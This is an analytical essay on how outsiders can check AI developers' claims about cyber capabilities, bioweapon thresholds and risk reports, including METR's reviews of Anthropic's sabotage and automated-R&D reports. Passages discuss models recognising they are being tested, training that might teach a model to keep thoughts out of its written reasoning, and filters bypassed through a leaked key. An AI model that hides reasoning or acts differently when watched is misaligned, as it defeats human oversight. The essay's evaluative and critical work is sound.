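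Zorz lists other limits that AISI reported. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the standard Windows protections, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and the software lacked recent security updates. It also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) contains the same warning about safeguards, since the public uses the models with them on.

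No outsider could have discovered the configuration mistake. By reporting it, AISI let readers discount the claim by the right amount and gave them some reason to expect it to report other mistakes. But the mistake shows that a private range can contain a serious error even when specialists helped build it and reviewed its design. AISI's earlier ranges may contain errors that nobody has noticed.

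### Pooling published scores

A group with no special access can still collect published scores. Epoch AI did this in June 2026 with about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. Few models had been tested on all of them, so an average would have been misleading. Epoch instead adapted its general index of AI ability, which estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the published results. This method can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks, provided enough models have some benchmarks in common.

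On the resulting scale, models had improved along a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. It reached in April 2026 a level that the trend predicted for about November. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The overlap between the intervals is not a good reason to call the models equal, because an error in the trend line would shift both estimates in the same direction.

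Epoch had to make several judgements to get these numbers:

- For several tests, including AISI's exercises and its later runs on The Last Ones, Epoch read scores off published charts because it had no table of figures to use. Misreading a chart by a point or two is a small error beside an interval ten months wide.
- AISI reported how often a newer version of Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower but not how many steps it completed on average. Epoch needed the average, so it left out one of the model's most striking results.
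- The makers of ExploitGym, a set of 898 real flaws, told Epoch privately that only 60 to 70 per cent of them could be fully exploited. Epoch treated 65 per cent as a perfect score and found that any ceiling from 50 per cent upwards gave similar results.

Pooling benchmarks also does not remove the need for trust, because many of them are private. Epoch names four that account for much of the model's lead: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and SCONE-Bench. Anthropic created SCONE-Bench and reported that Mythos Preview exploited every flaw in it that the company tested the model on. ExploitBench's makers have posted complete run records for the other models Epoch included, but not for the April version of Mythos Preview, so Epoch took that version's scores from the benchmark's website.

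Still, the benchmarks come from several organisations with different interests, and all four point the same way, so a single careless or biased tester could not have produced the pattern. The pooled estimate is therefore better evidence than any one private score, although the size of the lead remains quite uncertain.

### Two versions of one model

Some sceptics had looked at similar evidence and concluded that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released without a catastrophe. Epoch AI traced much of this disagreement to the use of the name "Mythos Preview" for two versions, an early internal one and a considerably stronger one that Anthropic gave to its Glasswing partners on 7 April.

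AISI had tested the early version first. It later received the newer one and published the results in May, in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model tested | Finished The Last Ones | Finished Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |

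GPT-5.5 matched the early version of Mythos Preview but not the newer one, so people who disagreed about whether the two models were equal could both be right, depending on which version they meant. In its April post, AISI did not tell readers that the results were for an earlier version than the one the partners were using. Labelling each score with the model version would have prevented most of the argument without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

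The table alone does not prove that the newer version was better. If the two versions were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap at least as large as three successes versus six would occur by chance in more than a third of such comparisons. The first completions of Cooling Tower and the harder benchmarks in Epoch's pool make it more likely that the improvement was real.

Easy tests added to the confusion, because the best models already scored near the maximum on several of the benchmarks that people first used to compare the two models. AISI's short exercises had the same problem. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with one-fortieth of the budget it had on the ranges. AISI acknowledged that it could no longer measure such models well with these exercises.

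### Small models and the showcased flaws

Anthropic had published full details of a few flaws, so outsiders could check whether finding them required a restricted model. AISLE, a start-up that sells its own AI system for finding flaws, ran this check within days. Its founder describes the results in a post on the company's website (Fort, *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*).

AISLE gave eight small or cheap models the faulty piece of code from FreeBSD, explained what the code did, and asked them to look for security problems. All eight found the flaw. The smallest model uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder: by AISLE's own grading, one model worked out the whole problem, another got most of the way, and a third declared the code secure.

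Fort acknowledges that AISLE's test was limited. The models saw only the faulty function, often with a hint about what to look for. They had no tools and could not run anything. Anthropic's model, by contrast, had to search an entire operating system, where most of the work is deciding which of many thousands of functions to examine.

A reader called Chase Brower then noticed that one of the small models still reported a flaw in the code after FreeBSD's developers had fixed it. AISLE gave its models the repaired version and added the results to the post. In 13 of 19 runs, the models reported a flaw that no longer existed. Three of the models reported a flaw every time, in both the faulty and the repaired code, so their success on the faulty code is no evidence that they can recognise a flaw.

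False alarms at that rate would make a broad search useless. In a program with 10,000 functions, ten of them faulty, a model that caught all ten but also flagged 13 in every 19 sound functions would produce about 6,800 false alarms. The rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because a recently repaired function looks very much like a faulty one. AISLE plausibly argues that a good surrounding system can filter out such mistakes, but its experiment did not include one.

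The test did show that a model need not be exceptional to recognise some of the showcased flaws once someone has found the right place, but many readers took it to show more. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* names Bruce Schneier and the AI critic Gary Marcus among those who quoted it, and objects that the models had been told where to look. Fort replied in a comment on the essay's LessWrong copy that the small-model test was a toy experiment and that AISLE's full system had found previously unknown flaws in heavily checked software.

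That system is a better comparison, but it does not support the claim about small models, because AISLE has used a range of models in it, including Anthropic's. In a later post, AISLE compared its record with Anthropic's using only public lists of flaws. This favours AISLE, because Anthropic was still withholding nearly everything Mythos Preview had found. AISLE acknowledges in the post that both companies may have findings that are not yet public.

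AISI has made a fuller comparison by running freely downloadable models on its own exercises and ranges. It found that these models trailed the best restricted models by less than in 2025, when the gap was six to ten months. But the results cover progress only up to February 2026, and AISI warned that they did not predict whether downloadable models would match the later jump to Mythos Preview.

AISLE's evidence is weaker still on exploits. The models it tested could discuss how an attacker might use the FreeBSD flaw, but none proposed the method Mythos Preview had used to get around a practical obstacle. Several suggested alternatives, which AISLE did not test. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a second attempt to repeat Anthropic's findings with public models. That attempt also left open the possibility that Mythos Preview was better at building exploits.

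AISLE's test had weaknesses, but it was the easiest of these checks to criticise because the company published its transcripts and anyone could download several of the models it used. Brower found a serious gap within two days using only a small model and the repaired code. Nobody outside AISI could test The Last Ones in the same way.

### curl and the rise in recorded flaws

Maintainers who let Mythos Preview search their own code could judge its findings directly. One was Daniel Stenberg, the founder of curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Stenberg never received the promised access, but someone who had it scanned about 178,000 lines of curl's code and sent him a report listing five "confirmed" security flaws. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, says the curl team accepted one as a low-severity flaw, judged three to be false alarms,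 and considered the other an ordinary bug. (Epoch AI counts all four rejected findings as false alarms.) The report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, nearly all of them real.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing". The result is disappointing for a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release, but curl is an unusual case. Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl in less than a year, so the easy flaws had already been fixed. Epoch took the result as a sign that earlier tools had already found nearly everything Mythos Preview could have found.

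Later events at curl suggest another explanation. A few weeks after the scan, Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* reported twelve confirmed flaws waiting for publication, and researchers using AI were sending the project more than one report a day. Most of those flaws were probably in the code when Mythos Preview scanned it, so the scan seems to have missed flaws that other people then found. Nobody has said how much computing the scan used. If it used much less than Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, its results are weak evidence of what a full search of curl would find.

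Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations that were using Mythos Preview. The count was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. Epoch expected the figures to keep growing because flaws often enter the public records some time after their discovery.

But these organisations were also searching much harder than before. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use of its models, and OpenAI was paying for a similar programme. Suppose a company used to spend $10,000 a month searching its code and found ten serious flaws. It now spends $50,000 with a new model and finds 36. That is 3.6 times as many, but each flaw costs about $1,400 to find instead of $1,000. Flaws usually get harder to find as the search goes on, so the new model might still be better, but the totals can't show whether it is.

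Statements from the partners have the same weakness. Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as highly as an elite security researcher, and Palo Alto Networks said that AI models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Epoch points out that these companies received free access and are not neutral. Palo Alto Networks was describing OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's.

Epoch concluded from several organisations' tests that Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits, as Anthropic had claimed. AISI's results on its ranges support this. Epoch could not say whether the model was much better than its predecessors at finding flaws on a fixed budget. It suspected that the model mostly raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better, though Anthropic's dashboard later showed that maintainers often disagreed with Claude's severity ratings.

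Epoch found no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models. The closest alternative was a private Anthropic test in which a model searches for a flaw and then tries to exploit it. Mythos Preview caused at least a crash in 76.7 per cent of cases, compared with 61.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The lead is real but moderate, and the test combines both skills and only Anthropic can run it. To measure flaw-finding alone, an independent tester would have to give Mythos Preview and an older model the same code and budget, then count the real flaws each found.

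## Company claims about biological and chemical weapons thresholds

Outsiders could check part of Anthropic's case for Mythos Preview by running small models on the software flaws the company had published. They can rarely check tests of biological and chemical weapons capabilities in a similar way, because the questions are hazardous and few people can judge the answers, so most readers have only the company's own text. In September 2026, Anthropic argued in such a text that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons.

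### Two thresholds and a change of wording

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 defines the two thresholds for chemical and biological (CB) weapons in the company's safety policy. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use known types of weapons that could cause a catastrophe. A model reaches CB-2, which concerns new types of weapons, if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main obstacle to developing them. A well-resourced team could then complete the whole project with the model instead of recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

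Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities, although it is not certain that the model passes the threshold. That decision needs little proof, since a mistake would only mean stricter safeguards than necessary. The CB-2 verdict is negative, so its reliability depends on how hard the testers tried to elicit the capabilities.

The verdict also depends on the threshold's wording, which Anthropic changed between its first two risk reports, in February and August 2026. The old threshold covered models that could "significantly help" a threat actor, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. When Anthropic released the earlier Mythos 5, it called its CB-2 judgement "much less clear" than for previous models and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. So a model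 can give a capable team a lot of help and still fall below the current threshold.

This does not prove that Mythos 5 crossed the old threshold. In Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the threat was a new weapon far more damaging than COVID-19, so significant help with something less destructive would not have counted. But "below CB-2" was a weaker assurance in September than it would have been in February. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable scenario to put first, but worries that Anthropic now considers only that one. He also thinks companies should need much better reasons to relax a rule when a model is about to reach it. Both versions of the threshold are public, so readers can debate the change without seeing the withheld evidence.

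### What Anthropic offered as evidence

| Evidence on CB-2 | Who took part | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert red teaming | Three chemistry experts and a group of biology experts | Nobody rated the model as equal to a world-leading expert |
| Red teaming by science fellows | Anthropic staff | Plans were only marginally feasible |
| Defensive planning exercise | Five teams of biologists and AI specialists | Graders could not reliably tell specialists' plans from generalists' |
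| RNA modelling and design | 57 people, for comparison | The model beat at least three-quarters of them |
| Prediction of virus-shell assembly | No human comparison | The model beat a simple use of a standard protein model |

In red teaming, people try to get dangerous help from a model and then judge what they got. Anthropic's experts rated the help from 0 to 4. A 0 meant the model offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search, a 2 meant it saved an expert meaningful time, and a 4 meant it supplied insights only a world-leading expert could offer. The biology experts' median score was 2. Two of the three chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while the third gave it a 0.

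Three chemists are very few to show that something is absent, especially when they disagree this much. If they were a random draw from all comparable chemists, there would be a 5 per cent chance that none of them gave the model a 4 even if 63 per cent of all such chemists would have. With ten raters, the same 5 per cent chance would correspond to 26 per cent of chemists. Ratings of Mythos 5, a similar model, add some support to the claim, since Anthropic reports that no expert has yet given any model a 4. The biologists' median is less helpful than it looks, because a weapons team would need only one member who was unusually good at using the model.

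Anthropic relies more on the experts' descriptions than on their scores. Red teamers said the model rarely produced new ideas and tended to return to the same design however they prompted it. It failed to challenge weak questions, sometimes misreported what published papers had found, and gave figures that proved to be guesses. It also dismissed practical obstacles until someone objected. Users who didn't know the subject carried forward these errors, which more knowledgeable users tended to catch.

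This argument is good because a team that needs an expert to catch the model's mistakes has not replaced the expert. But the red teamers generally worked with an earlier version of Mythos 5.1, from which Anthropic had removed the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat worse in that version. It says that similar weaknesses are easy to find in the finished model and that the problem modestly reduces its confidence. Outsiders cannot tell how much the two versions differed in these weaknesses.

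The planning exercise is the best evidence against the verdict. Frontier Design Group, an outside firm, paired five biologists with people skilled in using AI and gave the teams 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams had a plant disease specialist and three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Frontier Design Group and Anthropic concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

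That is close to what CB-2 describes, a model making up for missing specialists, but the evidence is limited. The teams wrote plans without having to make them work in a laboratory, and the specialists still noticed technical problems that the model had missed. No team worked without the model, so the participants' opinion that they needed it is untested. Five teams are also too few to show whether generalists usually do as well as specialists.

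### The RNA task and the question of effort

Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, supplied the two automated tests. In one, the model receives measurements for a set of RNA sequences, predicts the scores of others and proposes new sequences that should score highly. Dyno had already given this task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. The sequences are unpublished, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

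The human participants were told to spend no more than two to three hours on the task. The model could use tools for up to two hours and had a graphics processor for its calculations and an allowance of one million tokens. Although the time limits were similar, a million tokens cost $50 at the list price of Fable 5.1, the general-release version of the same model, while a specialist paid $200 an hour would cost $400 to $600. Models often do better on hard problems with more computing power, and a well-funded weapons team would spend more than $50.

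Anthropic's own results suggest that Mythos 5.1 had not reached its limit. It improved on every measure in a second version of the task, where it could read eight scored reports from an older model's attempts and had 24 hours and two million tokens. Because Anthropic changed the reading material, time and token allowance together, the results don't show how much each contributed. A chart of scores at several budgets, with everything else held constant, would answer that question while revealing almost nothing to an attacker.

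But a higher score on this task would probably not have changed the verdict, because Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 already matched the best human performers and describes the test as an early indicator, "necessary but insufficient". Weak elicitation is a bigger concern in the expert red teaming, where the verdict rests on what the model failed to do. Anthropic does not report how many hours each expert spent or how experienced the experts were at using AI models. It acknowledges that getting the most scientific help out of a model is difficult and error-prone even for researchers who have used such models extensively. It also found that better prompting and tools partly fixed the model's weaknesses, although it still lacked ideas and knowledge.

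On the public evidence, Anthropic's verdict that Mythos 5.1 falls below CB-2 is more likely right than wrong. The model was only modestly better than Mythos 5, and the weaknesses Anthropic lists are specific and would hinder a real project. But this evidence does not rule out that better users would have got much more out of the model. Anthropic has limited the damage from such a mistake by giving Mythos 5.1 the same extra restrictions on advanced biology as Mythos 5, even though it places both models below CB-2.

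### The STREAM standard applied to the verdict

Readers can use the STREAM reporting standard to identify exactly what a company's text omits. Its criteria fall under six headings: the threat a test relates to, how the testers built and scored the test, how they elicited the model's best performance, how the model did, what its performance was compared with, and how the company interpreted the results. McCaslin and colleagues wrote the standard for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. They regard red teaming and uplift studies as different methods that raise many of the same issues.

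Some criteria call for hazardous details, such as a sample question with its answer. A developer can still meet the standard if it withholds these details and publishes the third-party statement that McCaslin and colleagues recommend. They mark the criteria where this is most likely to be necessary, and a developer can do the same for any other detail it reasonably considers unsafe.

One criterion is whether the report gives "falsification" conditions, the results that would have overturned the company's conclusion, and whether the company registered them in advance. Anthropic comes close to meeting it for individual tests. On the RNA task, it counts beating the 75th percentile of human participants as one notable result and beating the best participant as another. It applies these benchmarks to the same scoring measure it used in earlier system cards, even though it now thinks other measures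 separate recent models better, so it did not choose the measure to suit this model.

Anthropic gives no such conditions for the CB-2 verdict itself. Mythos 5.1 passed the first RNA benchmark and the benchmark for the virus-shell test, and the verdict did not change. Readers do not know whether a 4 from one expert would have changed it or whether several were needed. Reed and colleagues had found the same omission in the reports of three companies in spring 2025. Stating the condition would not weaken security, and it would make the next verdict easier to judge because Anthropic could not decide after seeing the results which weaknesses were disqualifying.

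Other AI companies also face pressure to rely on judgement. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* covers eight companies and finds that the publicly described benchmarks they reported most often all saturated quickly, meaning the best models soon scored near the maximum. Anthropic's CB-1 tests are in a similar state. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks where anything above 0.80 counts as notable, and 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts averaged 0.221. Anthropic plans to retire another test because it doubts that the scores predict success in a laboratory. As tests like these become less useful, companies' claims depend more on the opinions of a few experts, which are harder for outsiders to check than scores.

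### What a reviewer with access could settle

Several outside organisations contributed to Anthropic's evidence. SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped develop the virology tasks, Dyno graded the RNA results, and Frontier Design Group ran the planning exercise. Anthropic does not report that anyone outside the company reviewed the CB-2 verdict as a whole. It did publish findings from METR, an outside testing organisation, on another risk, the automation of AI research.

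Outside review is feasible in biology too. SecureBio has reviewed a recent Anthropic risk report using non-public evidence. Reviewers with such access can still reach unfavourable conclusions. METR saw non-public material and still judged, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that this section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

For Mythos 5.1, a reviewer with the red-team transcripts could start with the chemist who gave the model 0. The transcripts would show whether the chemist asked poor questions or the other two were too easily impressed. The reviewer could also ask the finished model the questions the earlier version failed, and find out how long each expert had worked. These checks would help show whether elicitation was weak. A short public statement, such as "the finished model repeated most of the errors", could report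 the results without revealing hazardous information.

The most valuable part of such access is the right to ask follow-up questions. A company decides what to put in a system card before it knows what readers will doubt. Any reader may notice that an expert's score does not fit the written comments, but only a reviewer with access can ask why.

### How a randomised trial could be published

Anthropic lists "uplift trials" among its methods for Mythos 5.1 but reports no separate results from one, and gives no scores for people who worked without the model. Many uplift studies are randomised controlled trials, which assign people at random to work with or without the model so that the more skilled or motivated people don't end up mainly in one group.

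Such a trial can be largely public even when its subject is sensitive. Suppose researchers recruit 60 people with no laboratory experience and give them a week to learn a harmless procedure, such as growing yeast to a set purity. Half can use a chatbot and the internet, and the other half can use only the internet. Twelve of the 30 with the chatbot succeed (40 per cent), compared with six of the 30 without it (20 per cent). The standard error of the difference is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 30 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 30), or about 11.5 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval for the chatbot's effect runs from −3 to 43 points, so it includes both no benefit and a very large one. With 150 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from 10 to 30 points, which is clear evidence of a benefit.

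To judge that result, readers need the group sizes, the rules for assigning people, the model version, the time allowed and the number of successes. None of these would help anyone build a weapon. If the procedure itself were sensitive, the researchers could withhold its details and publish everything else. They would have to explain why the procedure is a fair substitute for the dangerous work, and an independent specialist could check that explanation in private.

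McCaslin and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models, which described the company's own controlled trial of whether AI helps people plan and acquire biological weapons. They consider such trials potentially very valuable, but less so when outsiders cannot examine the method.

Trials like the yeast example suit CB-1, which concerns people with basic training, because researchers can recruit hundreds of such people. CB-2 concerns replacing a small number of world-leading specialists. A trial could compare the work of competent biologists using the model with that of the specialists, much as the planning exercise did, but there are too few specialists for a large comparison group. Evidence on CB-2 will therefore probably remain less precise than evidence on CB-1, however much companies publish.

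### Filters that did not run

Once a company accepts that a model may have reached a threshold, its claim that the model is safe depends on safeguards. Anthropic judges the risk from CB-1 capabilities to be low because of measures that include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones. The public can't see whether these classifiers are running everywhere they should be.

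In its February risk report, Anthropic listed real-time classifiers among its protections and rated the risk from known types of weapon "very low but not negligible". In August it disclosed that, between May 2025 and April 2026, the classifiers had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. The Next Web, citing the August report, wrote that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers that CB-1 is meant to cover.

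The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It turned off the blocking and also the logging, so Anthropic had no record of dangerous conversations and could find them only by going back to the raw transcripts. The company later had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message that people had sent during the eleven months. Sonnet 5 marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, which used the same systems.
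- 378 came from deliberate red-teaming exercises.
- 62 came from neither, and staff read all of them.

Staff also read 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations covered topics with both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

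That conclusion is reasonable for the 62 transcripts but weaker for the 378. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. An attacker in that role would have had an excuse to ask dangerous questions, and their transcripts would have been among the 378. If about 34 of the 378 had been harmful, a random sample of 30 would have had roughly a one in 20 chance of missing them all. Staff could have read the other 348 in a few days. The result also depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 failed to mark.

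Anthropic has since raised its rating of the February risk from very low to low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog post about the report, calls this a "quiet retroactive downgrade", although Anthropic published both the mistake and the correction. Nothing suggests that the people who wrote the February report knew about the gap, and Anthropic says they had not considered the feedback platforms as a possible source of risk. The safeguards they described existed and worked on other traffic, but their rating was wrong because they assumed that the safeguards covered all traffic.

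A reader in February could not have found the error. Better reporting of weapons tests would not have exposed it either, because STREAM covers tests of what models can do, not whether safeguards are switched on. Anthropic says the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it does not know about. It learned of a separate lapse on the same platforms only because of an outside tip. A few contractors had obtained a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview without its biological filters for about two weeks.

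The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to help govern the company, can now require an external review of the risk reports, but had not done so for the August report. A review of only the company's reasoning might have missed the gap in filtering, because the reasoning was sound if the filters were running. An auditor with a contractor's account could have found the gap by sending a message that the filters were supposed to block, which the model would have answered.

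## METR's reviews of Anthropic's unredacted risk reports

The non-profit METR published three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and May 2026. Anthropic showed the reviewers material that it withheld from the public and answered their questions. METR agreed each time that the risk was very low, but in the third review it found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this and that Anthropic had misreported a survey that its case largely relied on.

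### The first two reviews

Anthropic wrote the first of these reports as practice for duties that its safety policy might later impose, as Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain in their summary. It covered the risk of sabotage, meaning that the models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers received the full and redacted versions of the report, a draft critique by another Anthropic team, sample data from tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had used to place Opus 4 below one of its thresholds.

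METR then sent Anthropic a list of assumptions and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. For example, METR wanted to assume that nobody had trained the model in a way that quietly reduced a relevant ability, and that Anthropic was not withholding anything else that researchers would consider essential. Such a list helps because reviewers cannot ask about facts they don't know exist. If a company confirms that it has left out nothing essential, any serious omission makes that confirmation false. METR published the list but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

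METR asked Anthropic whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces while working on a problem. Such pressure could teach a model to keep some thoughts out of its notes, which would make innocent-looking notes weaker evidence. Anthropic first replied that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of the report. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest, but it would probably have stood if METR had not followed up.

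METR had fewer ways to check the other answers. It planned to interview employees who had not seen their employer's replies, but had interviewed only one by publication. That employee's account did not substantially contradict the company's. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. These checks could catch an honest mistake but probably would not have stopped a company determined to mislead the reviewers.

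The exchange still improved the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor problems. After Anthropic revised the report, the final review listed three significant and nine minor problems.

The second review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, was published in March 2026 and covered a similar report on the newer Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewers read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and asked more than two dozen questions. They judged that publishing the passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without teaching the public much about the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. They also reported that the hidden text had not greatly influenced their conclusions. Without that statement, readers would have to wonder whether the argument depended on text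 they could not see.

Anthropic told METR privately that one published experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated what Opus 4.6 could do. METR became slightly less worried about the ability it tested, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. METR also withdrew several criticisms after hearing from the company, and labelled each one as resolved in private. In some of these cases, readers can see that Anthropic satisfied METR but not what Anthropic said.

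METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was "very low but not negligible", with two main reservations. Opus 4.6 might have recognised that it was being tested, which would make its good behaviour less reassuring. Anthropic had also offered little evidence about the limits of what the model could do without human help. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, which METR did not trust to detect dangerous new abilities.

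### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic used the same survey in its February 2026 risk report to support a claim that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research and development in important fields. It argued that this was so because the model could not yet replace even an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic worries about such automation because an AI system that could do AI research might speed up the development of more capable systems.

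Automated tests could no longer support that argument. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set. On another it scored 0.613, and Anthropic had decided beforehand that only a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its policy updates that judging whether the model had reached that level now required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

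Anthropic therefore asked 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The company wrote in its risk report that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

Three people had originally said that such a replacement was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic had disclosed these answers, and its follow-up with all five people, in the model's system card. It said they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

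Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and a summary of these follow-up conversations for the third review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR called the published sentence inaccurate. It suggested saying instead that fifteen participants put the chance below 50 per cent after the follow-up and that one did not directly answer. This correction reveals nothing sensitive, so secrecy did not justify publishing the stronger claim.

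A careful reader of the system card could have noticed that five of the 16 had at first disagreed, but finding the missing answer required access to the follow-up.

METR considered the answer options a more serious problem. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so Anthropic's table of results would have looked the same whether all 16 employees thought the chance was 2 per cent or 45 per cent. Only the lower estimate would support a claim that the risk is very low. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1 per cent, or letting people write in any figure.

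The follow-up could also have biased the result, because Anthropic contacted only people whose answers implied a higher risk. Suppose five people say yes and eleven say no, and two people in each group have misread the question. Contacting everyone would change two answers in each direction and leave the number of yes answers at five, but contacting only the five who said yes would reduce it to three. METR rated this a minor problem. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard to change an answer, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

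METR thought the survey's wording might also lead employees to understate what the model could do. Participants read at the start that Anthropic would use their answers to help decide whether the model had reached a threshold. The heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

METR also doubted that employees could judge the matter well, because its earlier trials with software developers had found that people are poor at estimating AI's effect on their own work. The survey lends some support to this doubt, as participants' estimates of how much Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity ranged from 30 to 700 per cent. METR wanted a larger sample, but surveying 160 people would not have fixed the problems with the answer options, the one-sided follow-up or the heading.

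### A correct conclusion without adequate support

Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in Anthropic's argument. The company treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields because it assumed models would automate AI research first. METR thought this assumption was probably right but wanted an argument for it. METR also objected that AI could dramatically speed up research without fully automating it. If models wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, research might go far faster even though Anthropic could truthfully say that models had not replaced its researchers.

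METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the risk report. Further private evidence from Anthropic, including examples of the model's mistakes, lowered METR's estimate of the risk but did not settle the question. METR agreed because of its own tests of the model and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated any of the fields in question.

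The flaw in this argument matters even though its conclusion is true, because Anthropic must make a similar argument about each new generation of models. A survey that cannot distinguish a 2 per cent chance from a 45 per cent chance could give the same reassuring result for a dangerous model.

Public use is good evidence because Anthropic does not control it. Many skilled people try the model with their own prompts and tools on problems testers didn't think of, and some of them would be eager to announce a striking result. This partly makes up for weak elicitation, the usual problem with claims that a model cannot do something. METR had also relied on public use in March, when it said it would have been less confident about sabotage without several uneventful weeks of it.

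This evidence is limited because a rival company that used Opus 4.6 to speed up its own AI research might well keep that secret. Public experience also accumulates only after release, so Anthropic could not have used it to judge in advance whether releasing the model was safe.

### Models that the public never uses

Reviewers don't get this evidence from public use when a model stays inside a company. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a publicly released model can automate AI research. The reviewer also thinks that three months of public use would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing without a credible report of this ability if the model has it, and a 100 per cent chance if it doesn't. After three months without such a report, the reviewer's estimate should fall to (0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8), or about 1 per cent.

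Now suppose the company uses the same model only internally, among a few hundred employees bound by confidentiality. Outsiders would probably hear nothing whether or not the model had the ability. If the chance of hearing nothing about a capable model is 95 per cent, the probability that the model has the ability falls only from 20 to about 19 per cent.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered an unreleased model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes "Model 2" as more capable than Claude Mythos 5, and The Next Web reported that Anthropic had no plans to release it. More such models may follow. Mills (2026) wrote in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public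 ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

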